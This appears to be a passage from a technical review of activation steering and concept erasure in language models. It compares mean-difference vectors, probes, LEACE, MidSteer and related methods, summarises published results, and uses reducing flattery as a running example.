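The gradient $g(h)$ depends on the input, so $g(h)\cdot v$ can be positive on average and still negative for many prompts. Suppose that a flattering answer differs from a plain one by (1, 0) for 70% of prompts and by (−1, 1) for the other 30%, perhaps because the model represents praise for a person differently from praise for a poem. The mean difference is (0.4, 0.3). Adding it pushes the first group towards flattery, since its dot product with (1, 0) is 0.4, but pushes the second group slightly away, since its dot product with (−1, 1) is −0.1. More pairs would give a more precise estimate of (0.4, 0.3), but adding it would still push the second group away from flattery.

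Im and Li's theorem that the mean difference is the best constant shift is compatible with this. In the notation of the sampling formula, with $\delta$ as the difference for one pair, $d$ as the true average and $T$ as the total variance of the differences,

$$E\lVert \delta - v\rVert^2 = T + \lVert d - v\rVert^2$$

Setting $v = d$ removes the second term, but no constant vector can reduce $T$. In the earlier example, $d$ had a squared length of 4 and $T$ was 400, so the best possible vector reduces the average squared distance between the two sides of a pair from 404 to 400, or about 1%.

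### The mean difference against other vectors

Im and Li begin with an idealised case in which every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same vector $v^{*}$. Then $T = 0$, and the mean difference is exactly $v^{*}$. The differences don't vary, so they have no first principal component. The first principal component of the activations themselves points along whatever varies most among the texts, such as their subject, and may be nearly perpendicular to $v^{*}$. As explained earlier, a classifier's weights are sure to point along $v^{*}$ only at the first training step.

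They then compared the four vectors on Llama 2 7B Chat, using seven sets of two-option questions about behaviours such as accepting correction and seeking wealth. They applied each vector at layer 13, with a multiplier between 0.5 and 3 chosen on separate questions. The table shows results averaged over the seven behaviours. The first two columns give the share of questions on which the model chose the answer showing the behaviour. GPT-4 also rated free-form answers out of ten, and the last column gives the difference in rating between adding the vector and subtracting it.

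| Vector | Steered towards | Steered away | Free-form difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 75% | 18% | 1.09 |
| Classifier weights | 57% | 28% | 1.65 |
| First component of differences | 53% | 41% | −0.05 |
| First component of activations | 53% | 45% | 0.24 |

The mean difference clearly did best on the two-option questions. On free-form answers, the classifier had the larger average effect because of one behaviour, accepting correction, where it moved the rating by 7.58 points, compared with 2.28 for the mean difference. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of a vector's direction from that of its length. Im and Li scaled the principal components to length 1 and allowed a multiplier of at most 3, so those vectors may have had little effect partly because they were short.

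A further test covered only questions on which the unsteered model already favoured the target answer. Adding the mean difference lowered the probability of that answer for all seven behaviours, by between 7 and 53 percentage points. Adding the classifier's vector raised it slightly for every behaviour. Im and Li attribute the drop to how the mean difference is built, which is to move negative activations to the positive side without accounting for activations already there. In the flattery example, adding (3, 4) to the average flattering activation (5, 5) gives (8, 9), which is further out than any answer in the data. It would make sense to check each activation first and steer only those that aren't already on the positive side.

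### Which behaviours respond to steering

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measured how often adding a vector shifts the model's answer in the wrong direction. It used 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, each answered with "Yes" or "No", or "A" or "B". For each set, the thesis computed a mean difference from 250 pairs in Llama 2 7B Chat and tested it on 500 other questions. It measured how much the vector changed the gap between the scores, or logits, of the two answer tokens.

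Steering helped on average, but it moved about a third of the inputs away from the target. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across the behaviours, and was around half for the six that responded worst, which is no better than chance. These figures ignore the size of the change, so some of these shifts were presumably too small to alter an answer.

Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviours would respond, and one is the agreement between pairs mentioned earlier. The individual differences had similar lengths in all 36 sets, but where they pointed in different directions they cancelled and left a short average. A typical difference was about twice as long as the average in the most steerable sets ($T/S$ of about 3) and more than four times as long in the least steerable ($T/S$ of more than 15), where $S$ is the squared length of the average.

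The second predictor is how well the two groups separate along the mean-difference line. The thesis projects every activation onto that line and computes the discriminability index

$$d' = \frac{|m_{+} - m_{-}|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_{+}^2 + s_{-}^2\right)}}$$

where $m_{+}$ and $m_{-}$ are the groups' average positions on the line and $s_{+}$ and $s_{-}$ their standard deviations. A higher $d'$ went with larger effects and fewer inputs moving the wrong way. When the groups overlap heavily, a position on the line says little about which behaviour the model is representing, so a shift along it has no consistent meaning.

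The thesis also measured separation along the directions found by LDA and logistic regression. Along these directions, the two groups of activations hardly overlapped, even in the least steerable sets. But the thesis fitted those classifiers to 1,000 activations, each with 4,096 dimensions, and measured separation on the same activations. With more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can nearly always separate the groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Separation along the mean-difference line is much less prone to this problem, so it is more informative.

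Sampling error doesn't explain the failures. Most vectors computed from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs, about what the sampling formula gives for a $T/S$ of 15. Better prompts did not help. The thesis compared seven ways of building each contrast set, such as adding an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, or adding five worked examples. The vectors differed widely, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, but the share of inputs moving the wrong way stayed between 29% and 43%.

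In that experiment, pairs with an instruction in the prompt and no answer filled in agreed so closely that 10 were enough to reach a cosine above 0.95 for most behaviours, but steering was no more reliable. Giving every pair the same instruction makes the differences alike without making the behaviour easier to steer. High agreement is therefore useful for comparing behaviours whose pairs were built the same way, but not for comparing ways of building pairs. The study covers one model from 2023 and reports correlations, so the same thresholds may not apply elsewhere.

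### Which traits a vector can express

Two-option questions don't cover most of what people want from a writing assistant. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* tests 36 stylistic preferences in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each preference, the researchers tried two layers and a range of steering strengths, then kept the setting that expressed the preference most strongly while scoring at least 75 out of 100 for coherence. Judge models gave all the scores.

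In both models, the ten most effective traits included bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions, capitals for emphasis, and formal and informal tone. The ten least effective included rhyme, screenplay format, tweet style, question-and-answer format, third-person narration and conditional sentences. Emojis worked well only in Qwen, and onomatopoeia only in Llama. The researchers suggest that vectors work best for styles that models already tend to use and that affect the whole text. This fits the intervention, which applies a constant shift. A formal tone is relevant to nearly every word, but rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines, which a constant shift cannot single out.

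Heyman and Vandeputte's experiments with formatting instructions support that explanation. On Gemma 2 9B, a trained constant vector at one layer raised compliance only from 11% to 13%. A vector whose strength varied from token to token raised it to 66%, and a written instruction raised it to 86%. They did not tune the strength in this test, and the constant vector might have done somewhat better if they had.

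The vectors for the 36 preferences also lost much of their effect when the models wrote summaries and emails instead of answering the kind of short questions the vectors came from, such as how to improve at public speaking. Many traits became much weaker, especially in summaries. Second-person narration and headers transferred poorly in both models, though tweet style improved. The judge and its scale changed along with the task, so some of the apparent loss may come from the scoring.

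Combining traits was even harder. The table shows both scores, out of 100, when two vectors are added. "Tuned" methods keep the strength chosen for each trait, while "unit length" scales every vector to length 1, averages them, and applies the average at a common strength.

| Method | Qwen: expression | Qwen: coherence | Llama: expression | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned, overlap removed | 47 | 37 | 57 | 56 |
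| Tuned, different layers | 50 | 41 | 53 | 48 |
| Tuned, averaged | 45 | 48 | 52 | 65 |
| Unit length, layer 16 | 37 | 97 | 46 | 95 |
| Unit length, layer 20 | 56 | 76 | 49 | 88 |

Every method expressed the traits 16 to 40 points less strongly than separate steering did. With four traits, most methods produced no measurable expression or pushed the text away from the preferences. Geometry explains part of the weaker expression in the unit-length methods. The average of $n$ perpendicular unit vectors has length $1/\sqrt{n}$ and gives each trait only $1/n$ of the push it would get alone. With four traits, the vector is half as long and each trait gets a quarter of the push. This explains why coherence rose with the number of traits while expression fell. A higher strength would restore some expression but reduce coherence, and it would have to be tuned again for each number of traits.

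### AxBench: good detection, weak steering

AxBench compares steering a model with prompting it. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tested each method at two layers of Gemma 2 2B and two of Gemma 2 9B. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a random text containing the concept above a random text without it. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the concept, relevance and fluency ratings described earlier, so one weak rating lowers it sharply, and an answer rated 2, 2 and 0 scores zero. The researchers chose the steering strength for each concept on five instructions and tested it on five others.

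| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with small adapters (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe weights | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The mean difference was statistically tied for first place at detection, but at steering it scored about a quarter as high as a written instruction. The probe detected concepts equally well but steered less than half as well as the mean difference, as expected from the distinction between filters and patterns. Detection was also an easy task here, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

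The way the data was built probably made the mean difference look worse. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts that contained each concept, while Gemma wrote those that didn't, in response to different instructions. Each mean difference therefore includes general differences between the two models' writing, a confound of the kind that Eldagla and colleagues measured.

Results also depend on which concepts are tested. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises these concepts as often very fine-grained and not organised by domain. Making a model mention a bridge in every answer is a different task from making it flatter users less. In the experiments by Xenos and colleagues on personality traits and emotions, the plain mean difference performed much closer to a short written instruction. It scored higher than the instruction on both in Gemma 2 9B, tied with it on personality in Llama,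 and scored lower in the other three cases.

### Where the comparison stands now

Steering methods have improved considerably on AxBench since 2025, but the mean difference has not. Contrastive Covariance Steering narrowed the gap without training. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the low ranking of sparse autoencoders and chooses a separate steering strength for each feature. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), a trained additive shift scored 0.867 on Gemma 2 2B and LoRA scored 0.914, under a different protocol from the original benchmark's.

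Heyman and Vandeputte overtook prompting by imitating it. They ran the same answer through a model with and without an instruction and subtracted the activations. The result is the shift that the instruction itself causes at each token, and its size turned out to vary greatly, with strong changes at some tokens and almost none at others. They therefore let the strength depend on the activation:

$$h \;\to\; h + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w\cdot h + b)\,v$$

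Training adjusts $w$, $b$ and $v$ so that the steered activations match those of the instructed model. Applied at all layers, this method scored 0.871 on Gemma 2 2B and 1.120 on Gemma 2 9B, on layer 20's set of concepts. Prompting with a written instruction scored 0.731 and 1.075, and steering with the mean difference scored 0.178 and 0.322. The trained method beat prompting because its responses expressed the concept more strongly, though on the 2B model they were somewhat less relevant.

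Varying the strength explains only part of this success. On the 9B model, a constant vector at a single layer, trained to imitate the instruction, scored 0.903, the same as its token-by-token counterpart and nearly three times the mean difference's score. A constant shift can therefore steer fairly well, at least in that model, but the mean difference was a poor choice of shift for these data. The trained vector probably did better partly because the imitation compares activations for identical text, so differences between writers cancel.

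The lead over prompting disappears when the test measures more side effects. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models, measuring knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness and social bias as well as the AxBench ratings. They also had one model write both sides of each pair in response to the same instruction, which avoids the confound in the original data. No activation method expressed concepts more strongly than a written instruction without also doing more damage overall. Increasing the strength generally increased both the effects and the side effects. When the prompts were in other languages, the target concept often still appeared, but relevance and fluency fell further.

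Prompting thus remains the better default for adding a new behaviour with little harm to the rest of the model. Steering strength can be adjusted continuously, and steering can produce stronger expression of the behaviour than an instruction does. It can also increase compliance when combined with an instruction. On the formatting test, Gemma 2 9B complied 86% of the time with the instruction alone and 93% with the instruction and the token-dependent vector together.

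### Directions from broad preference data

Nearly all these experiments use contrast sets built around a single behaviour, which is the favourable case. The pairs in a broad preference dataset differ for many reasons, so their differences should be much less aligned. At a $T/S$ of 100, a typical difference has a cosine of about 0.1 with the average difference, compared with about 0.5 in the most steerable of the 36 question sets.

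Separation is also likely to be poor. Galatolo and Beloucif's probe was about 60% accurate on HH-RLHF, which corresponds to a $d'$ of about 0.5 if the two groups are equally large and normally distributed with equal spread. Under the same assumptions, the mean-difference line would separate new examples no better than the best linear direction, and the probe's accuracy of over 75% on Nectar corresponds to a $d'$ of about 1.35 or more. Nobody appears to have measured the share of inputs that such a general direction moves the wrong way, but both predictors suggest that it would be high. This is consistent with Diaconescu's finding that a general direction hardly beat chance at favouring users' preferred answers.

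A broad direction may still steer some traits reliably. Vectors express overall style best, and style is also much of what preference labels reward, according to the features that DSPA and Movva and colleagues found. Adding the direction would therefore mostly make answers more structured, longer or more polite, whatever the dataset's stated purpose. Someone who wants candour or less flattery would do better to select the pairs in which that quality decided the label, even if only a few hundred remain. They could then check how well those pairs agree, and compare the steered answers with answers produced by a one-sentence instruction.

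## Projecting the direction out

Orthogonal projection, $h' = h - (h\cdot u)\,u$, removes the part of each activation $h$ that lies along a unit vector $u$ and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. If $u$ points along the difference between the mean activations of flattering and plain answers, the two means differ only along $u$, so the projection makes them equal. Steering, by contrast, leaves the two groups as far apart as before, so a linear probe can still separate them.

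### Hiding a label from linear readers

Equal averages are all that linear erasure requires. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that three conditions are equivalent. No linear predictor of the label beats a constant guess under any convex loss, the groups have the same average activation, and every number in the activation has zero covariance with the label. For a binary label $z$, the last two conditions are linked by

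$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,z) = p(1-p)\,d$$

where $x$ is an activation, $p$ is the share of examples with $z = 1$ and $d$ is the mean difference. The covariance is therefore zero exactly when $d$ is.

An edit of the form $Px + b$ turns the mean difference $d$ into $Pd$, so it erases the label exactly when $Pd = 0$. This condition doesn't restrict what the edit does to other directions.

An edit that only shrinks the component along $u$ does not erase it. If the component falls to a tenth of its size, a newly fitted probe can compensate with a weight ten times as large. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) shows this for a family of soft filters that shrink some directions without deleting any.

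### The smallest edit

Many edits satisfy $Pd = 0$, including one that sends every activation to the same point and destroys everything else as well. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes activations least, measured by the average squared distance. It whitens the data, projects out the direction related to the label and then reverses the whitening. For a binary label, this simplifies to

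$$r(x) = x - \frac{d^\top \Sigma_x^{-1}(x-\mu)}{d^\top \Sigma_x^{-1} d}\; d$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average and $\Sigma_x$ the total covariance. The weights $\Sigma_x^{-1}d$ point along the LDA direction. LEACE thus uses the LDA direction to measure how far to move an activation, and moves it along the mean difference. Plain projection uses the mean difference for both.

Suppose, as in the earlier LDA example, that the first number in an activation rises with both flattery and informality and the second with informality alone. The data now have mean zero and total covariance

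$$\Sigma_x = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_x^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the groups differ only on the first number, with $d = (1, 0)$. Plain projection sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(0, x_2)$. Its average squared change is the variance of $x_1$, which is 2.

For LEACE, $\Sigma_x^{-1}d = (1, -1)$, so the fraction in the formula is $x_1 - x_2$. Subtracting it from the first coordinate turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(x_2, x_2)$. The average squared change is the variance of $x_1 - x_2$, which is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1. An answer at (3, 1) moves to (0, 1) under plain projection but only to (1, 1) under LEACE.

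Both edits erase the label, because their results depend only on $x_2$, whose average is the same in both groups. Any edit that sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(ax_2, x_2)$ does the same, with an average squared change of $2 - 2a + a^2$. Plain projection sets $a = 0$. LEACE sets $a = 1$, which keeps the part of $x_1$ that informality explains and minimises the change, because the best linear prediction of $x_1$ from $x_2$ is $x_2$ itself.

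*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that two projections that delete the same directions lead to identical predictions if someone then retrains a linear classifier without a penalty on its weights. But a language model's later layers aren't retrained when someone edits its activations, so the choice of projection can affect its output. A layer that estimates informality from the first number would receive zero after plain projection but $x_2$ after LEACE.

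Belrose and colleagues measured the difference by erasing information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, at every layer of several language models. They fitted the edits one layer at a time, because each edit changes the activations that reach the next layer. In LLaMA 7B, LEACE raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. A method that doesn't adjust for correlations between activation values raised it to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 from guessing by word frequencies alone. Removing random directions left the loss at 0.69. A researcher who used only the cruder projection would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

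### When the label of each example is known

LEACE has to estimate from an activation how far to move it. If the label of every example is known, a smaller edit is enough. EleutherAI derives this variant, called Oracle LEACE, which for a binary label is

$$x' = x + (p - z)\,d$$

When the two groups are the same size, the edit moves every flattering answer back by $d/2$ and every plain answer forward by $d/2$. The two groups then have the same average, midway between the original two. In the example, each answer moves by 0.5, so the average squared change is only 0.25.

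However, Oracle LEACE's edit depends on the label, so it can leave a trace of the label in the data. Suppose one number in the activation is always a positive whole number, and its average is 0.6 higher for flattering answers than for plain ones. Oracle LEACE makes the averages equal by adding 0.3 for plain answers and subtracting 0.3 for flattering ones. The number then ends in .3 for every plain answer and .7 for every flattering one, so the decimals reveal the label. In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on data edited this way often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data.

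Ordinary LEACE cannot add information about the label, because it applies the same function to every activation. Oracle LEACE needs a label for each text, so it suits the analysis of a frozen model on labelled data such as existing preference pairs. It cannot be used to edit a model while it generates text, because the answer has no label yet.

### From erasing to switching

Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, connect the two forms of erasure. They prove that plain projection is the special case of LEACE for standardised data, meaning data with mean zero, variance one in every direction and no correlations. In that case $\mu = 0$ and $\Sigma_x$ is the identity matrix, so the LEACE formula becomes

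$$r(x) = x - \frac{d\cdot x}{d\cdot d}\,d$$

which is orthogonal projection. The two also agree on centred data whenever $d$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma_x$, the same condition that makes LDA agree with the mean difference. Raw activations will rarely satisfy it exactly.

Doubling the amount that LEACE subtracts reverses the covariance with the label instead of removing it. In the example, $(x_1, x_2)$ becomes $(2x_2 - x_1, x_2)$, which swaps the two group averages. Gaintseva and colleagues call this LEACE-Switch and prove that it is the smallest affine edit with this effect. It makes flattering answers plain, but it also makes plain answers flattering.

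MidSteer is their method for switching in one direction only. It uses separate labels for a source concept and a target concept, with covariances $k_1$ and $k_2$, and requires the edited activations to have the covariance with the source label that the originals had with the target label. For one pair of concepts, the solution is

$$f(x) = x + \frac{k_1^\top \Sigma_x^{-1}(x-\mu)}{k_1^\top \Sigma_x^{-1} k_1}\,(k_2 - k_1)$$

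The fraction measures how strongly the source concept is present, and the edit moves the activation towards the target by that amount. For a text about the target concept, the fraction should be near zero, so the activation should hardly move. If $k_2 = 0$, the formula is LEACE.

In one set of tests on Llama 2 7B, Gaintseva and colleagues replaced the concept of horses with motorcycles, dogs with cats, and chihuahuas with muffins. They edited every self-attention layer and had a judge model score how much of each concept appeared in the output, from 0 to 10. Across the three pairs and a range of steering strengths, MidSteer balanced making the switch with preserving unrelated concepts, such as cows, pigs and legislators, better than LEACE-Switch or doubled plain projection did.

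The image results show that much of MidSteer's advantage comes from a test that rewards one-way switching, which the other two methods cannot do. All three methods turned horses into motorcycles about equally well in the image generator SDXL. When the prompt asked for a motorcycle in the first place, the score for how well the picture matched "motorcycle" stayed at 70.7 with MidSteer but fell to about 53 with the other two methods.

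MidSteer has no such advantage on a preference dataset alone. Every answer is either chosen or rejected, so the two covariances are exact opposites, $k_2 = -k_1$, and the formula becomes LEACE-Switch. To switch in one direction only, MidSteer needs other texts that are neither chosen nor rejected. Gaintseva and colleagues estimated the total covariance from 50,000 samples and the covariances with the concept labels from 1,000.

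### What linear probes can still find

LEACE guarantees that no linear predictor can predict the label better than guessing, but only on the data used to fit LEACE. A nonlinear predictor may still recover the label, and the model may still show the behaviour.

Sampling error limits this method. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the guarantee does not automatically extend to new data. Projecting out an estimate at an angle $\theta$ from the true mean difference leaves a fraction $\sin\theta$ of that difference's length. In the earlier example with $T/S = 100$, this is 71% with 100 pairs, 30% with 1,000 and 10% with 10,000. With 1,000 pairs, the estimate has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true difference, which is good enough for steering, but a probe may still detect the remaining 30%.

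When a dataset is confounded, projecting out its mean difference leaves part of the target direction in place, however many pairs are used. In the earlier example, the mean difference was $0.3\,v_{\text{candour}} + 0.4\,v_{\text{length}}$, which has a cosine of 0.6 with candour. Projecting it out makes the averages of the chosen and rejected answers in that dataset equal. But the difference between the averages of candid and evasive answers of equal length is still 80% as long as before. The projection also shortens the difference between long and short answers by 40%, although length was not the target.

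A label can also remain linearly readable within subgroups of the data that LEACE was fitted to. Suppose 70% of flattering answers are long, compared with 30% of plain ones. If flattering and plain answers had the same average among long answers, and also among short ones, the overall difference between them would come only from length:

$$d_{\text{flattery}} = (0.7 - 0.3)\,d_{\text{length}}$$

This is zero only if length, too, can no longer be read linearly from the activations. Erasing flattery across the whole dataset therefore either erases length too or leaves flattery readable among answers of similar length. He et al. prove this for any two associated binary labels.

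They tested it on image embeddings, the vectors that a vision model computes for a picture. After LEACE, information about the erased attribute remained within groups in all four models they tested on photographs of faces, across 85 pairs of attributes. Their own version of LEACE removes the difference within each group. On chest X-rays, it recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with ordinary LEACE. In the flattery example, it would keep length, so someone could still guess flattery from length but not from any other linear information.

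The same problem probably explains a result from Belrose and colleagues. They removed gender from the embeddings of short biographies in BERT, an early language model from Google, and used a linear classifier to predict each person's profession. Without retraining, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical gap between men and women in how often it predicted their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining it on the erased embeddings raised the gap to 0.158. Evidently, gender could still be read within individual professions even though it couldn't be read across all the biographies.

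### What nonlinear readers can find

LEACE only equalises the two groups' averages. In the earlier example, chosen and rejected answers had the same average length but different spreads, so $d$ is zero. LEACE therefore changes nothing, and a nonlinear rule can still tell the groups apart.

In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) tried to recover gender from BERT embeddings of biographies with a small neural network. They also tested their own method, LEOPARD, which uses a projection chosen to make the two groups' whole distributions match. The version in the table applies a form of LEACE first, then keeps only 150 of the 768 dimensions.

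| Embeddings | Gender recovered | Profession predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| After LEACE | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| After LEACE and LEOPARD | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Constant guess | 53.5% | 33.5% |

After LEACE, linear classifiers can't detect gender, but a nonlinear one still can, almost as well as before. LEOPARD prevents both from detecting it, but also removes a good deal of information about professions, some of which is related to gender. The pattern was similar for single words, where a neural network still distinguished masculine from feminine words 96.3% of the time after LEACE.

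Even if one neural network fails to recover an erased label, a better one might succeed. According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), existing nonlinear methods offer only limited guarantees of complete erasure. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can stop every nonlinear model from recovering the label without damaging the data, unless someone knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the data could contain the label in encrypted form.

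Linear erasure is still useful when the computation that uses the result is simple. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used LEACE to remove a document's language or source from embeddings meant for comparing documents by content. This never reduced performance on the paper's tasks, whereas removing the main direction of variation caused a strong decline on a general benchmark. A language model's later layers, however, are nonlinear and can in principle use whatever information LEACE leaves behind.

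### Whether the behaviour goes away

Later layers can also rebuild what an edit removed. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, examined a transformer that estimates the distances of galaxies from images and brightness measurements. They used LEACE after the first of its 12 blocks to erase information about how spread out a galaxy looks. A linear probe explained 90% of the variation in this property before the erasure and none after it. After the second block's attention layer, a new probe explained 91%.

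The rebuilt version did not fully replace the original. After the property was erased, a probe at the end of the model could explain 0.865 of the variation in distance, down from 0.918. That drop was about five times the drop caused by an eraser fitted to shuffled labels. The probes read an average over all tokens, so individual tokens may have kept information that the next attention layer could combine differently. An erasure that passes a test on averaged activations may therefore still be incomplete.

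Some language models show the same effect in their answers. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studies models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. In one of them, Ouro, projecting out a concept from the prompt changed 29% of the answers in the main test. Projecting it out only in the second loop changed none, because later loops derived the concept again. Removing ten directions in that loop had an effect, so the recovery depended on the edit being narrow. Later components in ordinary transformers also often compensate for the loss of earlier ones, which *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) calls self-repair. Erasing a concept at every layer, as in the test on parts of speech, makes it harder to rebuild but also does more damage.

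Even an erasure that lasts may not produce the desired behaviour. In the first flattery example, flattering answers had an average reading of 7 along the mean difference and plain answers had an average of 2. LEACE gives both groups an average of 4.5. If the model's tone depended on that reading alone, every answer would be moderately flattering. Plain projection gives every answer a reading of 0, which is on the plain side here but might not be in another dataset. Subtracting the direction is a more direct way to make a model less flattering than erasing it.

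Only the model's output can show whether a behaviour has gone, and studies of erasure often don't test it. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* found that LEACE lowered the accuracy of newly trained linear probes on a language model's activations, but the study generated no text after the erasure. Belrose and colleagues, who introduced LEACE, called for tests that measure behaviour and cover concepts narrower than parts of speech.

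### Damage to correlated properties

One test that does measure output also shows that erasure can remove more than its target. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters gave Llama models sentence openings such as "the plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each profession had one score for how strongly stereotypes link it to men and another for the gender the word itself denotes, as with "waiter" and "waitress". They wanted to erase the stereotype and keep the factual gender. The table shows how much a one-point rise in each score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she", so 1 means no influence.

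| | Llama 2 7B: stereotype | Llama 2 7B: factual | Llama 3 8B: stereotype | Llama 3 8B: factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Plain projection | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three edits nearly removed the influence of stereotypes, slightly reversing it. They worked on the output because the researchers edited the last layer. Only a linear step remains between that layer and the scores for the next word, so it is enough to prevent a linear function from recovering the label, and no later layer can rebuild it.

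Plain projection did the most damage to factual gender, as expected from the two-number example. LEACE did less damage but still cut the factual effect by more than half in Llama 3 8B, so a small average change to the activations can still change a particular property a lot.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters propose SPLICE, which requires the edit to satisfy $Pd = 0$ and also to preserve the covariance between the activations and a property worth keeping. In the two-number example, suppose the covariance with informality is (1.5, 1). Among the edits of the form $(ax_2, x_2)$, only $a = 1.5$ preserves it. Adding this condition raises the average squared change from 1 to 1.25.

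SPLICE preserved more factual gender than LEACE in both models, but it did not restore the original behaviour. In Llama 2 7B, the factual effect ended up well above its starting value. SPLICE also sometimes fails when applied to middle layers, where most steering happens.

When two properties overlap in many directions, protecting a few may not be enough. In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) edited eight layers of a language model to remove gender stereotypes while protecting 12 to 22 directions per layer for factual gender. The edits erased at least 99% of the covariance with stereotypes, but also 57–69% of the covariance with factual gender. The model's general performance hardly changed, so a standard benchmark would not have revealed the loss. Projecting out a flattery direction probably puts deserved praise and ordinary encouragement most at risk, so anyone who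 does it should test the model on good poems as well as mediocre ones.

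## Whether a direction shows where a behaviour resides

Changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations at one layer is only weak evidence that the behaviour is normally determined there. For example, adding a flattery direction at layer 14 could make a model's answers more flattering even if another layer normally determines how flattering they are. In many interpretability papers, researchers use a probe to find a promising location, edit the activations there, and treat a change in behaviour as confirmation that they have found where the behaviour is determined.

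### Reading, editing and computing

Papers often treat three findings as one: that a probe can read a label at a layer, that an edit there changes the behaviour, and that the model computes the behaviour there. One can easily be true without the others, because every layer adds to a running total that all later layers use.

In a hypothetical model with 32 layers, layer 10 computes whether praise suits the answer and adds the result to the residual stream, and layer 20 uses that result to choose words. If nothing erases the result, a probe can read it at every layer from 10 to 32. Adding the flattery direction at layer 5 changes the answer because the addition stays in the residual stream until layer 20 uses it, but adding it at layer 25 does nothing. A probe could therefore give a clear reading at layer 30, where adding the direction has no effect, and steering could have a strong effect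 at layer 5, where the model computes nothing about flattery.

Researchers can get evidence about the computation itself by disabling a component, checking that the effect disappears, and restoring the component. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) did this for two tasks that require a model to track a changing state. In one task, disabling a single attention connection at layer 22 removed 94% of the effect of editing the state, and restoring the connection brought the effect back. In the other, no single component accounted for more than 24% of the effect, and a route of four connections accounted for 69%. The state took up only one or two of 3,584 directions in both tasks, so a model can represent a state in very few directions and still spread the computation that uses it across several components.

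### The best edit at a random location

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether successfully steering a model towards truthfulness at certain locations shows that truthfulness resides there. They started from inference-time intervention (ITI), an earlier steering method that acts on attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens. For each of the 1,024 heads in their model, Alpaca 7B, ITI trains a probe to tell true from false answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong. It then adds a mean-difference direction at the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.

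Wang and Veitch first compared these 16 heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads, applying the same recipe to each set. The selected heads did far better on a score that combines truthfulness with informativeness (p ≈ 10⁻⁸). However, ITI uses the same activations to select heads and to compute the directions it adds, so a head with a poor probe may also get a noisy direction and could fail for that reason alone.

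Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best possible edit at each location. They arranged the TruthfulQA answers into preference pairs, with the true answer as chosen, and trained the edit with a relative of DPO. At each layer, the edit changes the residual stream $x$ to

$$x' = x + (a\cdot o)\sum_{h\in H} W_h b_h$$

Here $o$ contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and $W_h$ is the matrix through which head $h$ writes to the residual stream. Training determines the vector $b_h$ for each head in the chosen set $H$ and the weights $a$ that control the edit's strength.

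The best edit at the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training the output matrices of every head in the model. The best edits at random sets of heads often worked just as well, which undermines what would normally be excellent evidence that truthfulness resides in the selected heads. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 random heads one at a time, and 5 of them matched the full training, though none of those 5 had an accurate probe.

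Suppose truthfulness resided in exactly one of the 1,024 heads, and editing that head always succeeded. Edits to about 5 in 24 random heads also succeed, so success would be only 4.8 times as likely at the right head as at a wrong one. A successful edit would therefore raise the probability that the edited head is the right one from 0.1% to about 0.5%.

Later layers receive only the running total, which doesn't show each head's contribution. Any head that can write a suitable vector early enough can therefore control the behaviour, whatever that head normally does.

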